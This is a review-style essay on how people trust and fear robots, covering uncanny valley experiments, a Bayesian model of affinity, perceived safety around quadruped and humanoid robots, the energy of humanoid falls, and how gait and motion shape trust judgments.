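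The dip in money was smaller than the dip in liking, as Atlas of Science reports, and much less reliable. It disappeared when the researchers looked only at unemotional faces, and the edited faces didn't produce the same dip. Mathur told Discover that trust is "more context-dependent" than likability. The paper's highlights say only that the valley "may subtly alter" trusting behavior, which fits these results better than the abstract's claim that the effect "penetrated even more deeply" into people's decisions.

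A robot in the investment game has no task to fail at and can only be generous or mean, so the money players send it may reflect something like the relation-based trust that Law and Scheutz describe. iCog's *trusting the uncanny valley* distinguishes trusting a brother to repay a loan, which involves his intentions, from trusting a ladder to hold, which doesn't. Mathur and Reichling interpreted the game as evidence of the first kind of trust, but players might instead trust the robot as they would a sturdy ladder. Under either interpretation, the game provides little evidence about whether a supervisor would let the robot load a truck unwatched.

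The game also cannot show undertrust, because there was no correct amount to send. Sending money pays off only if the robot returns more than a third of what it receives, and players had no way of knowing whether it would.

In *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust*, Oudah, Makovi and colleagues (2024) had 730 people play the same game to look for the reason behind the dip. They first generated five series of faces running from machine to human and had 1,000 people rate them. Two series didn't produce a proper valley, one because pleasantness never dipped and the other because the faces didn't become steadily more human-like. The researchers used the series with the deepest dip, so their experiment can't show how common valleys are. On average, players sent more than half of their money to every robot in that series except the uncanny one.

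Participants also rated each robot's agency, meaning its ability to plan and act, and its experience, meaning its ability to feel. The amounts they sent correlated with agency, which accounted for about 65% of the variation between images. When players gave money with no chance of a return, the amounts correlated with experience instead. The uncanny robot seemed more able to feel than the one before it in the series, but slightly less able to plan and act. People may therefore have sent it less because it seemed less capable of repaying them. But robots that looked more pleasant also seemed to have more agency (a correlation of 0.90), so dislike alone would explain the amounts nearly as well.

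In a follow-up with 150 new participants, the researchers described the robot as either able or unable to plan its actions and control itself. People sent more to a robot described as having those abilities, and its picture no longer made a detectable difference. The follow-up compared only two pictures, the second and the second-to-last in the series, so it isn't clear that a description would offset the effect of the uncanny face. But the result fits the idea that a robot's looks matter less to people who have better information about it.

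### Why an almost-human robot looks wrong

One old explanation of the uncanny valley is that people dislike things they can't classify. If so, the faces they like least should be the ones they find hardest to sort into "robot" or "human". *Uncanny but not confusing* (Mathur, Reichling and colleagues, 2020) tested this with photographs of 122 robots and 60 people, all with neutral expressions. At six sites in four countries, 358 participants rated each face for human-likeness and likability, on scales from −100 to 100, and sorted it by clicking one of two buttons. Software tracked the mouse because people torn between two answers tend to waver on the way to the button.

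There was a clear valley, but not where the explanation predicts. Liking reached a first peak of −18 for very mechanical faces, which scored about −81 for human-likeness. It then fell to −67 for faces that scored about −24, and rose to 60 for faces that were nearly or fully human. The faces that were hardest to classify scored about 42, where participants were evenly split over whether they were robots or humans. On average, people didn't dislike these faces, and almost everyone correctly called the most disliked faces robots. The researchers estimated that confusion accounted for almost none of the effect of human-likeness on liking.

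The curve also differs from Mori's. People mildly disliked even the robots at the first peak, which Mori placed well above neutral, and the valley was on the mechanical side of the scale, while Mori's was close to the human end.

Mismatched features are a better candidate explanation. A lifelike head on a metal body is easy to classify, but the parts don't belong together. *Understanding the Uncanny* (Strait, Floerke and colleagues, 2017) compared the two explanations using 60 photographs, ten of each kind in the table below. The mismatched robots included Albert Hubo, which has a mechanical body and a very human-like head. The hard-to-classify ones were androids such as the Geminoid DK, a copy of a living person. The 72 participants saw each picture for up to 12 seconds and could press the space bar to remove it sooner. They then gave their reason and rated how eerie the picture was.

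| Picture | Eeriness rating | Removed early | Of those, removed because unnerving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical robot | 2.50 | 30% | 8% |
| Mismatched robot | 6.09 | 46% | 52% |
| Hard-to-classify robot | 3.57 | 32% | 32% |
| Ordinary person | 1.26 | 37% | 3% |
| Person with a bionic prosthesis | 4.50 | 27% | 9% |
| Person with all-black contact lenses | 6.05 | 48% | 51% |

Among robots, mismatch produced far more aversion than ambiguity did. The black contact lenses could support either explanation. Strait and colleagues chose them to make people look not quite human, which fits ambiguity, but participants also rated those faces as the most atypical of all, so the lenses may be another case of mismatch. General attitudes toward robots didn't help predict who would react badly, as none of the 48 correlations was significant.

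The table also shows that people don't always avoid what they find eerie. Participants found people with prostheses fairly eerie but removed their pictures least often, and usually said they kept looking out of interest. They removed pictures of ordinary people more often than pictures of mechanical robots, mostly because they were bored.

A mismatch between appearance and movement might unsettle people because they expect a human body to move like one, and an android's stiff movements break that expectation. In a brain-imaging study, *The thing that should not be* (2012), Saygin and colleagues showed people short films of an android making everyday movements, the woman it was modeled on, and the same android with its skin removed to expose the machinery. The android moved identically with and without its skin, and with the skin on it looked much like the woman. If only appearance or only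 movement mattered, the brain's response to the android should have resembled its response to the woman or to the exposed machine. It differed from both, most clearly in parts of the parietal cortex that link the visual processing of body movement to the brain's motor areas. Saygin concluded that the response depended on whether appearance and movement matched. The study used only one android, and a distinctive brain response doesn't show that people felt uneasy, let alone that they distrusted the android.

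### The valley as an equation

*A Bayesian framework for the uncanny valley in humanoid robot design* (Honda, Shibano and Yanagisawa, 2026) combines category confusion and mismatch in one mathematical model, which treats affinity as the opposite of surprise. In the model, an observer has some idea of how human a typical robot and a typical person look, and likes a face more the better it fits the category it seems to belong to.

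Let *y* be how human a face looks. For each category, *μ* is the typical value, *v* is the variance the observer expects among its members, and *s* is the variance that comes from seeing the face imprecisely. The face's fit to the category is the logarithm of a bell curve:

fit = −½ ln[2π(*v* + *s*)] − (*y* − *μ*)² / [2(*v* + *s*)]

The observer uses the two fits to judge which category the face belongs to. If robots and people are equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule gives

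P(robot) = exp(fit to robot) / [exp(fit to robot) + exp(fit to human)]

and P(human) is the remainder. Affinity is the average of the two fits, weighted by these probabilities:

affinity = P(robot) × fit to robot + P(human) × fit to human

In their main simulation, Honda and colleagues put the typical robot at 0 and the typical person at 10. They set *v* to 10 for robots and 1 for people, so the observer expects robots to vary a lot and people to vary little, and they set *s* to 2. A face at 6 then has a fit to "robot" of −2.16 − 36/24 = −3.66 and a fit to "human" of −1.47 − 16/6 = −4.13. The observer thinks it is 62% likely to be a robot, which makes affinity 0.62 × (−3.66) + 0.38 × (−4.13), or about −3.84. The same steps for other faces give this:

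| How human the face looks | Fit to "robot" | Fit to "human" | Probability that it is a robot | Affinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.16 | −18.13 | nearly 100% | −2.16 |
| 5 | −3.20 | −5.63 | 92% | −3.40 |
| 6 | −3.66 | −4.13 | 62% | −3.84 |
| 8 | −4.83 | −2.13 | 6% | −2.31 |
| 10 | −6.33 | −1.47 | 1% | −1.51 |

The values are all negative because they are logarithms of small numbers, and only the differences between them matter. Affinity is lowest at about 6, where neither category fits well.

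A second version of the model adds movement. If *a* is how human the robot looks, *m* is how human its movement is, and the observer perceives both equally precisely, the fit becomes

fit = −ln 2π − ½ ln *D* − [(*a* − *m*)²*v* + (*a* − *μ*)²*s* + (*m* − *μ*)²*s*] / 2*D*

where *D* = *s*² + 2*sv*. The term (*a* − *m*)² is the penalty for mismatch. With the same settings as before, a robot that scores 5 for both looks and movement has an affinity of −4.9. A robot like Saygin's android, with 9 for looks and 1 for movement, has the same average but an affinity of −12.9.

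Honda and colleagues chose these settings to illustrate the model and didn't fit them to anyone's ratings, so the table shows only that the equations can produce a valley, not that they describe what people do. The researchers also tested four predictions on 33 people, who rated the familiarity of faces blended from a robot and a person. The model predicts that a blurred view should make the valley shallower, and blurring did raise ratings for most of the faces in the middle of the range. However, it may have done so by hiding flaws that blended images often contain, such as half-transparent features. Three of the four predictions held. The other was that in-between faces would seem more familiar to people with only a vague idea of what robots look like.

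The version that leaves out movement has a bigger problem. In the worked example, the lowest point is at 6.0 and the observer is evenly split at about 6.3, so the valley is almost exactly at the category boundary, but Mathur and colleagues found the two separated by about a third of the scale. The mismatch term has better support, from both Saygin's android and the robots in Strait's photographs.

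### How much of Mori's curve survives

Mori's claim that movement deepens the uncanny valley has the weakest support of his claims. Piwek, McKay and Pollick (2014) tested it in *Empirical evaluation of the uncanny valley hypothesis fails to confirm the predicted effect of motion*, using computer-animated characters whose movement varied in realism. They found a valley when the characters were still, but movement didn't deepen it and made the character at the bottom more acceptable. Better movement generally improved the ratings. A physical robot might be different from an animation, and Castro-González and colleagues found that smooth movement made a robot with a human-like form more unpleasant. But the results from Piwek and colleagues contradict a general rule that movement makes an uncanny figure worse.

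Diel, Sato and colleagues (2023) also used moving faces in *The inversion effect on the cubic humanness-uncanniness relation in humanlike agents*. They showed 64 people videos of an android called Nikola, a computer-generated face and human faces, all making angry or happy expressions. In some videos, parts of the face moved late. Half of the videos were upside down, which makes it harder to take in a face as a whole. Uncanniness ratings followed a curve against human-likeness when the faces were upright and a straight line when they were inverted, as one would expect if the effect depends on noticing small errors in a face. But the evidence for the curve was weak, because it fitted the upright ratings barely better than a straight line did. The curve also had no valley, since uncanniness changed in only one direction as the faces became more human-like. The researchers suspect that all their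 faces were too realistic to show the less human-like side of a valley.

Whether a study finds a valley often depends on which faces or robots it uses. Researchers who use a few very human-like faces can miss the first peak, and those who use only obviously mechanical robots can miss the recovery after the valley. The evidence was ambiguous at best, according to a 2015 review mentioned in Discover. More than two-thirds of uncanny valley studies have found an effect, but journals tend to prefer positive results, so the true proportion may be lower. Diel and colleagues describe a more recent meta-analysis of 49 studies, in which liking followed a curve as robots became more human-like. However, the meta-analysis relied on a single likability questionnaire and mostly covered robots like NAO, which are far too unrealistic to fall into Mori's valley.

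A dip in liking seems fairly well established for photographs of real robots' faces. Where the dip falls and what causes it are less certain. It may come more from badly matched parts than from looking almost human.

### Does eeriness make people undertrust a robot?

Eeriness doesn't necessarily cause undertrust, because people can feel uncomfortable around a robot without expecting it to work less well. A hospital porter might hate sharing a lift with a lifelike android and still believe, correctly, that it gets 98 out of 100 deliveries right.

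The limited evidence suggests that the uncanny valley can lower liking without lowering trust to the same degree. *The Uncanny Valley in medical simulation-based training* (Grigoriou, Kamarianakis and Papagiannakis, 2025) describes four experiments on consumer robots in which a more human-like design made a robot seem warmer but worsened people's attitudes toward it, because they found it uncanny. Their judgments of its competence changed much less. In *Neural correlates of the uncanny valley effect for robots and hyper-realistic masks* (2025), participants rated robots, androids and people on ten scales. The uncanny valley dip appeared on three, all of which concern feelings: liking, friendliness, and how anxious or relaxed the face seemed.

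Even liking and eeriness don't always go together. In *Persistence of the uncanny valley*, Złotowski, Sumioka and colleagues (2015) had people interact with physical robots and found no significant correlation between the two. People preferred the machine-like Robovie R2 to the highly human-like Geminoid HI-2, but liking also depended on whether the robot behaved in a friendly way. A few photographs of a robot's face are therefore a poor basis for predicting how colleagues will feel about it, and a worse one for predicting whether they will rely on it.

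Appearance can still affect how people judge a robot's decisions. In *Moral Uncanny Valley* (2021), Laakasuo, Palomäki and Köbis asked participants to evaluate choices in moral dilemmas, some based on a rule and others on achieving the best consequences. Participants considered the same choice less moral when a human-looking robot made it than when a person or an obviously mechanical robot did. The researchers describe this as a first indication, and moral approval is not the same as confidence in a robot's abilities. But a supervisor who has to approve a robot's decisions, such as which of two patients to help first, might overrule a lifelike robot more often than a mechanical one that made the same decisions.

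Eeriness may also affect oversight without changing what people believe about a robot's work, because supervisors might check a robot less often if they find it unpleasant to look at. Strait's participants stopped viewing photographs of mismatched robots early more often than photographs of mechanical ones. Looking away from a photograph has no consequences, though, so people at work may behave differently.

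## What makes a robot look threatening, and is the look accurate?

People may also keep away from a robot because they think it could hurt them, whether or not they find it eerie. Researchers usually study this reaction as perceived safety, which covers how much danger a person sees in a robot and how comfortable they feel near it. Physical risk is separate from perceived safety, and Pagliarani and colleagues use machinery safety definitions for it, in which harm means injury or damage to health, and risk combines how severe the harm could be with how likely it is.

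People's beliefs about how dangerous a robot is can be right or wrong, unlike their discomfort around it. Questionnaires often average the two, so a low score for perceived safety doesn't necessarily mean that people expect to get hurt.

### What people react to

Small robots can seem harmless enough to touch. In *Non-verbal Interaction and Interface with a Quadruped Robot*, Shin, Evetts and colleagues (2024) took a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot about 59 centimeters long, around a university campus while a hidden researcher controlled it. Some people seemed scared and walked away, but most treated it like a real dog. They offered it a hand, tried to pet its head and stooped to its eye level. The researcher made the robot dance or stand up for people who approached, so its size wasn't the only thing that made it appealing.

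Distance and speed matter together, because a fast robot needs more room to stop. Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025), in *Integrating Perceptions*, combine them in an index that runs from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). For a robot *d* meters away that approaches at *v* meters per second and can brake at *a* meters per second squared,

index = [(*d* − *v*²/2*a* − 0.46) / (3.7 − 0.46)]^*ρ*

The term *v*²/2*a* is the stopping distance. The other numbers come from research on personal space: 0.46 meters is the edge of a person's intimate zone, and 3.7 meters is the start of public space. The exponent *ρ* is higher for a warier person. If *ρ* is 1 and a robot that brakes at 1 meter per second squared is 2 meters away, the index is 0.46 when the robot approaches at 0.3 meters per second and 0.39 when it approaches at 0.75 meters per second.

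Pandey and colleagues fitted *ρ* to the ratings of 61 people in a simulated rescue. It averaged 0.97 for bystanders and 0.29 for people whom the robot carried as casualties. With those values, the faster approach in the example scores 0.40 for a typical bystander and 0.76 for a typical casualty in the same physical situation. But the casualties rated their safety lower than the bystanders did (3.85 against 4.29 out of 5). Casualties probably come out as more tolerant in the model because the robot came closer to them. From the first trial to the second, casualties' ratings rose from 3.58 to 4.11, while their index fell from 0.88 to 0.83. *Integrating Perceptions* concludes from the index that repeated exposure made them feel less safe, but the ratings are more direct evidence and suggest they felt safer.

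*Safe Spot* (Hashimoto, Hagens and colleagues, 2024) describes a study by Xu and colleagues in which people wanted more distance from a four-legged robot when it stood still, because they couldn't tell what it would do next and worried it might move suddenly. In another study it describes, by Hauser and colleagues, people had a better experience meeting a four-legged robot if someone held it on a leash. A leash makes the robot look controlled, which is accurate only if the person holding it can stop the robot.

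Police and military uses affect the reputation of all four-legged robots. Moses and Ford, as summarized by Hashimoto and colleagues, analyzed Twitter posts and found that opinion swung between excitement and fear of "killing robots" as companies released advertisements and the media covered the machines. The art collective MSCHF put a paintball gun on a Spot and let strangers control it over the internet to show how easily someone could misuse one. These fears are about what the robot is used for and who controls it, so someone may be right to worry that a police robot will film them even if it never bumps into anybody.

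### Spot standing tall and crouching

Hashimoto and colleagues tested two styles of posture and gait on Spot. In the dominant style, the robot trotted on extended legs with its arm raised. In the submissive style, it crawled on bent legs with its arm pulled in. Both styles had the same maximum speed, 0.5 meters per second, and the same half-meter margin around obstacles.

The 21 participants each met the robot 32 times. In half the trials they walked toward it along a corridor 1.2 meters wide, and in the other half their path crossed the robot's. They saw each style eight times in each setting, in random order. Trackers on the participant's waist and the robot's back recorded their positions ten times a second. Afterward, participants rated how safe the encounters felt on a five-point scale.

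Participants rated the submissive robot safer than the dominant one (3.5 versus 3.2). Eleven of the 21 described the dominant robot more negatively, with words such as "intimidating", "scary" and "rude". Several disliked its gaze, and one felt intimidated because it was at eye level. They saw the hand at the end of the robot's arm as its face. But one participant thought the submissive robot's crouch looked like an animal stalking its prey and expected the robot to pounce.

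The robot's posture had no detectable effect on how participants moved. In the corridor, the estimated difference in how close they came to the two versions was less than a centimeter. They took slightly longer to reach their closest point to the dominant robot, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Where the paths crossed, participants reached the crossing point first in 81.5% of trials, and posture had no clear effect on who got there first.

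A robot's posture may therefore change how people feel without changing how they act, but this experiment was a weak test of how they act. The narrow corridor left people little room to keep farther away, and the researchers had told everyone to walk at a moderate speed and not to collide with the robot. In an open square, people might have given the taller robot more space.

The ratings also show that posture can mislead people. One participant called the crouching robot "cautious" and assumed that it would detect people in time, but nothing in its obstacle settings supported that. Whichever style the robot used in the corridor, people usually walked around it, and it changed course less than they did. Other reactions made more sense. A participant who worried about hitting the taller robot with a swinging arm had noticed a real difference, and a crouching robot doesn't have as far to fall.

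The 11 participants who had seen Spot in person or worked with it rated how safe they felt around it at 3.3 on average, while the 10 who knew it only from photos and videos gave 3.5. The researchers had expected people who had met Spot to feel safer. The difference is small, and the two groups may have differed in other ways, but some comments suggest how contact with a robot could lower confidence in it. One participant felt less comfortable near Spot after it seemed to stumble while turning, and another noticed that it sometimes stopped for people and sometimes kept walking. If the participants who already knew Spot had seen similar behavior before, their lower ratings may have been better informed.

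### Stress around four-legged robots

People can't easily adjust their sweat or heartbeat to please a researcher, so some studies measure these instead of asking questions. Gupta, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Human Stress Response and Perceived Safety during Encounters with Quadruped Robots*, had 17 people sit in an apartment while a Spot, a Go1 or both moved around them. A wristband measured their skin's electrical conductance, which rises in short bursts when a person is aroused. A chest sensor recorded their heartbeat, which tends to become more regular under stress.

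Both measures indicated more stress when robots were present than during a relaxing nature video that participants watched before and after. The change reversed during the second video, so fatigue or the passage of time probably didn't cause it. But the video was a very calm baseline, and the study had no condition in which a person or a robot vacuum cleaner moved through the room, so some of the stress may have been a response to anything moving nearby. Skin conductance also rises with excitement, and some participants may have enjoyed themselves.

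Robots that traveled through the apartment caused more stress than robots that searched it, although the searching robots spent more time near people. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the longer exposure made the searching robots more familiar. They also report that two robots were more stressful than one and suggest that robots should travel alone where possible. The evidence for that advice is weaker, because the difference appeared when the researchers pooled everyone's data but wasn't significant when they compared each person's responses across conditions (*p* = 0.139).

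### Humanoids and delivery robots on the street

Jang, Lee and colleagues asked in *Robots in the City* (November 2026) whether a robot makes a street look safer or more dangerous. They edited pictures of three streets in Seoul to show each one by day and at night, with no robot, a small wheeled delivery robot or a humanoid. Twenty-five people then saw pairs of pictures that differed only in the robot and chose the street that looked safer.

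| Choice by the 25 human respondents | By day | At night | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot over no robot | 51% | 68% | 59% |
| Humanoid over no robot | 19% | 37% | 28% |

When respondents compared the two robots directly, they picked the humanoid 24% of the time. They had read that the humanoid patrolled for security and helped pedestrians, so the two robots differed in their jobs as well as their bodies. Even with this protective role, most respondents didn't prefer the humanoid to an empty street at midnight. Despite the description, one woman found it hard to know the humanoid's purpose. Others worried about malfunctions, and some said that on a dark street a robot felt like something to rely on.

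The sample was small and included nobody in their 40s or over 60. The study also used still pictures, so it can't show how people would react to a robot walking toward them.

Jang and colleagues also gave the task to two language models, Qwen and Gemma, which answered as 500 invented people. Some of these answers predicted people's choices poorly. The models chose the humanoid over the delivery robot in only 4% and 5% of comparisons. When the invented people were matched to the human respondents by age and gender, Gemma chose the humanoid over an empty street 8% of the time by day and 65% at night, but the human respondents preferred the empty street in 63% of their nighttime choices. A city that relied on Gemma might wrongly conclude that most pedestrians would welcome humanoid patrols after dark.

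### How much energy a fall releases

One of the respondents, a man in his 30s, had seen a video of a humanoid that moved "like a seizure" when it fell, and worried about being near one. Rodney Brooks has the same worry, and in his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* he advises people to stay at least 3 meters away from a full-size walking robot. Most humanoids keep their balance by using powerful motors to pump energy into their legs when they become unstable. If the robot recovers, its legs push against the ground and take the energy out again. If it falls, the legs swing freely and can hit anyone in the way. Brooks was once too close to a Digit when it fell and hasn't dared go near a walking one since.

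Even without the motors, a falling robot carries a lot of energy. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, tested falls with a life-size humanoid that weighs 42 kilograms. Suppose a robot of that weight is 1.6 meters tall, has its weight spread evenly from head to foot, and topples like a plank. Its center of mass starts 0.8 meters up and ends near the floor. The energy released is mass × gravity × drop:

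42 × 9.8 × 0.8 ≈ 329 joules

For comparison, a 5-kilogram weight dropped from 1 meter releases 49 joules. The robot's head would hit the floor at nearly 7 meters per second.

The robot's slow walk gives a bystander little hint of this danger. Energy of movement is half the mass times the speed squared. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this formula as an index of the damage that a moving part could suffer in a collision. Walking at 0.5 meters per second, the same 42-kilogram robot has about 5 joules of this energy, and its fall would release more than 60 times as much.

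Small humanoids are also a poor guide to large ones. Brooks points out that doubling every dimension of a robot multiplies its mass, and therefore the effort needed to move it, by eight. In a fall, the center of mass also drops twice as far, so the fall releases 16 times as much energy.

| Height | Mass | Drop of the center of mass | Energy of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 m | 5.25 kg | 0.4 m | 21 joules |
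| 1.2 m | 17.7 kg | 0.6 m | 104 joules |
| 1.6 m | 42 kg | 0.8 m | 329 joules |

Real robots don't scale this neatly, but the table shows why someone who has stood comfortably beside a half-size humanoid has learned little about standing beside a full-size one. It also suggests that finding large robots more threatening is often reasonable.

How often robots fall on people is much less certain. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (Wen, 2026) collected 126 hazardous events involving humanoids from research papers, company reports and online videos. Falls onto a person made up 14.3%, strikes by an arm or torso 11.9%, and contact with a swinging leg 7.9%. These figures don't give the chance of an accident per hour of work, because they are shares of the events Wen found, and dramatic falls are more likely to end up online. In about 73% of the events, two or more warning signs, such as a slipping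 foot and a lurching torso, overlapped within about 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. A bystander who waits for the robot to look unsteady may have very little time to move.

### Robots that look safer than they are

Energy alone doesn't determine an injury. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, compare a needle with a foam ball that delivers the same energy, which hurts far less because it spreads the force over a larger area. It also matters whether the person can move away. In their model, the energy that goes into compressing the body is

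½ × [*m*ᵣ*m*ₕ / (*m*ᵣ + *m*ₕ)] × *v*²

where *m*ᵣ and *m*ₕ are the effective masses of the robot and the body part, and *v* is the speed of impact. If a 3-kilogram robot part hits a 1-kilogram body part at 1 meter per second, the blow carries 1.5 joules, but only 0.375 joules compress the body because it recoils. If a wall holds the body part in place, it absorbs all 1.5 joules. The same arm at the same speed is therefore more dangerous to someone standing against a wall, although it looks no different.

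Robots built to work beside people often have light arms and rounded edges, which reduce the danger. But Zanella and colleagues warn that people may assume this design makes a robot inherently safe and neglect other precautions. When a rounded arm picks up a screwdriver, the area that would hit a person shrinks to the screwdriver's tip. In their model, the highest safe speed is proportional to this area.

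Softness can mislead in the same way. Pagliarani and colleagues note that a robot that looks soft can still exert harmful force if it moves fast, has a lot of mass behind the contact or releases energy stored in its flexible parts. They also cite a caregiving study in which one brief interaction with a soft gripper significantly increased people's trust in robots. Some soft coverings offer protection. When Wang and colleagues dropped a 5-kilogram weight from 1 meter, 12 millimeters of a material that stiffens on impact cut the peak force from 86.8 to 11.2 kilonewtons. But a passer-by can't easily tell a protective layer from ordinary fabric. The test also measured force on a sensor, so it doesn't establish that the padded robot could safely fall on a person.

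A costume does not make a robot safe. *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026) describes a martial arts show at an amusement park in Xinjiang, western China, where a Unitree G1 humanoid hit a kindergarten boy in the abdomen during a spinning kick. The robot was wearing a clown wig, and the boy had leaned in close to it, according to *Kuriozalny wypadek w Chinach. Kopnięcie robota znokautowało dziecko* (Tokarz, 2026). He reportedly escaped serious injury. In March, another G1 had injured a child with a swinging arm while dancing at a festival.

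*Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reports that engineers said the robot was working "as intended" when it kicked the boy. If so, the robot performed its kick correctly, but with a child in range. A success rate for kicks or deliveries doesn't measure what happens to a person who gets in the way.

### When low trust is accurate

Someone can trust Digit to move totes and still refuse to stand next to it while it walks. Their trust has high functional specificity, meaning that they judge the robot's work separately from its balance. A questionnaire with a single trust score might classify them as distrustful, even though both of their judgments are correct.

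Keeping a distance can also make sense for someone who thinks an accident is very unlikely. Suppose being hit by a robot would be 10,000 times as bad for a bystander as having to walk around it. The detour is then worthwhile if the chance of being hit while passing close by is more than 1 in 10,000, so a bystander who is 99.9% sure that the robot won't hit them should still walk around it. Pagliarani and colleagues make the related point that people who overestimate a robot may end up in a collision they didn't expect, while people who underestimate it miss out on something useful.

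The experiments with Spot, the apartment robots and the Seoul street pictures measured people's reactions but not the danger the robots posed, so they can't show whether anyone undertrusted the robots. A person would more clearly be undertrusting a humanoid if they stayed 3 meters away because they thought it might fall on them, when its operator had switched it off and strapped it securely to a stand.

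## How do gait and motion change what people expect?

People also use movement to judge whether something is alive, what it is trying to do and how skilled it is. They need few cues to do this. In a 1944 experiment by the psychologists Heider and Simmel, most people who watched an animation of three moving geometric shapes described the shapes as having goals and thoughts. *Effects of form and motion on judgments of social robots' animacy, likability* (Castro-González, Admoni and Scassellati, 2016) draws on this line of research to suggest that a robot's movement may affect how alive it seems at least as much as its body does.

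### Life, intention and skill

Psychologists have since studied which features of movement create these impressions. Objects tend to look alive when they seem to move on their own, and a change of speed or direction can be enough to give that impression. The direction a shape faces can also make it seem to have an intention. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, shapes that moved at random looked alive if they kept their fronts turned toward a target, as though they were chasing it. In the 1970s, Johansson attached 12 lights to an actor's joints and found that observers who saw only the lights easily recognized a moving person. The lights still look somewhat alive when their positions are scrambled so that they no longer form a body.

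People react similarly to robots. Saerbeck and Bartneck varied the acceleration and curvature of the movements of a Roomba and a cat-like robot head. Both features strongly affected the emotions people saw in the robots, in much the same way for the two bodies. Harris and Sharlin found that fast movements toward a person looked aggressive even when the robot was shaped like a plant stem.

The most important of these impressions for a supervisor is how skilled the robot seems. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Takayama and colleagues in which robots seemed more competent if they showed forethought before a task and reacted to the result afterward, as cartoon characters do. But a robot can make these gestures whether or not it has planned anything. A robot that pauses in front of a shelf may look thoughtful when it is only waiting for a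 slow network.

### Baxter's smooth and mechanical arm

Castro-González and colleagues tested movement and appearance together using Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot. Each participant played at least ten games of tic-tac-toe against it. Some participants could see only one arm because a curtain hid the rest of the robot, while others could see its head, torso and both arms. The arm moved to the board either in a shallow arc, as a person's would, or in a series of short moves at right angles to one another. The robot used the same strategy in all these conditions, so how smoothly its arm moved did not indicate how well it played.

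Participants liked the robot more when it moved smoothly (4.88 against 3.73 on a seven-point scale), whether or not they could see the rest of it. For two other ratings, the effect of movement depended on the body. (Three of the one-arm figures below follow from the group averages that the researchers report.)

| What participants saw | How alive it seemed | How unpleasant it seemed |
|---|---|---|
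| One arm, mechanical | 3.40 | 1.79 |
| One arm, smooth | 3.39 | 1.73 |
| Full body, mechanical | 2.27 | 1.47 |
| Full body, smooth | 3.71 | 2.67 |

When Baxter moved mechanically, it seemed less alive with its full body showing than with only one arm showing. The researchers think participants may have been surprised to see a fairly human-like body move like a machine. If so, this is another mismatch between appearance and motion, as with Saygin's android.

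The full body seemed most unpleasant when it moved smoothly, though its unpleasantness rating was still low, at 2.67 out of 7. The researchers suggest this could be a new variant of the uncanny valley. But four of the five questions behind the rating asked about fear, menace, threat or danger, so it may be closer to perceived threat than to eeriness. The smooth movements were also quicker, and it is reasonable to be wary of a large machine moving quickly on the other side of a table.

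Neither the body nor the movement had a detectable effect on how trustworthy participants thought Baxter was. However, only 34 people took part in the four main conditions, 18 with smooth movement and 16 with mechanical movement. With groups of that size, an experiment has only about a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect of 0.47 standard deviations, the average effect of robot attributes in the experiments that Hancock and colleagues combined in 2011.

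Baxter's cheating may also have hidden an effect. In all four conditions, it won one game by putting its piece on top of one of the participant's. The researchers had it cheat because they worried that it would otherwise seem completely lifeless. In an additional condition, a single mechanical arm played fairly, and people rated its trustworthiness at 4.50, compared with 2.32 for the same arm when it cheated. Participants who had just watched the robot cheat may not have cared how smoothly it moved. The rating also combined "honest", "fair", "reliable" and "trustworthy", so it reflected the robot's apparent character as much as its ability to do a job.

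### Smooth and shaky robots

Van den Brule's thesis comes closer to a supervisor's problem because it varied how well the robot worked as well as how it moved. Participants wore a virtual-reality headset and stood across a table from a humanoid robot. On each of 60 trials, the participant saw one of two arm gestures on the front of a card, and the robot supposedly saw a gesture on the back. If both made the same gesture, the participant had to touch the card. Otherwise, the robot had to pick it up. After ten trials without a mistake, the robot made the correct gesture either 90% or 70% of the time. It either moved smoothly throughout or trembled on 30% of trials. Each participant saw only one version of the robot, and the analysis covered 49 people.

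Van den Brule's results fit the idea that people prefer a robot whose style matches its performance, so they should trust an inaccurate robot more when it shakes. The alternative was that the effects of style and performance simply add up, in which case people should trust the accurate, smooth robot most and the inaccurate, shaky one least.

| Robot | Cognition-based trust | Affect-based trust | Total |
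|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, 90% correct | 5.60 | 4.70 | 5.24 |
| Smooth, 70% correct | 4.51 | 3.95 | 4.29 |
| Shaky, 90% correct | 5.01 | 4.40 | 4.77 |
| Shaky, 70% correct | 5.02 | 4.89 | 4.97 |

Cognition-based trust covers the robot's reliability, competence and understandability, while affect-based trust covers faith and attachment. The thesis gives the total for the accurate, shaky robot as 4.28, which seems to be a misprint. The total is the average of nine cognition questions and six affect questions, which is 4.77, and this also fits the effect size in the thesis.

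Shaking raised trust in the inaccurate robot and lowered trust in the accurate one. Averaged across both levels of accuracy, people trusted the robots that moved smoothly no more than the shaky ones. Van den Brule compares this with a 1978 study by Richman, in which teachers rated the intelligence of children with cleft palates. More noticeable disfigurement went with lower ratings among children with high IQs and higher ratings among children with low IQs.

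He concludes that a robot should show uncertainty when it can't do a task well. Whether that would help a supervisor depends on why shaking increased people's trust. The inaccurate robots failed equally often, so if people expected fewer mistakes from the shaky one, at least one group was wrong. But if they thought the shaky robot was easier to understand, they may have trusted it for a better reason. The trust score doesn't show which explanation is right because it combines questions about reliability and understanding.

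The cognition scores suggest that shaking made people's trust less sensitive to the robot's accuracy. People who met a smooth robot trusted the accurate version much more than the inaccurate one. People who met a shaky robot gave both versions almost the same score, even though the inaccurate one made three times as many mistakes, so their trust had almost no resolution in Lee and See's terms.

The trackers on participants' heads and arms also showed that people who trusted the robot more tended to walk farther and faster. Van den Brule hopes that a robot could one day use such signs to estimate how much its user trusts it. The study provides less evidence about monitoring. The thesis says that people looked more often at the shaky robot, but the averages it gives show them looking at it less often.

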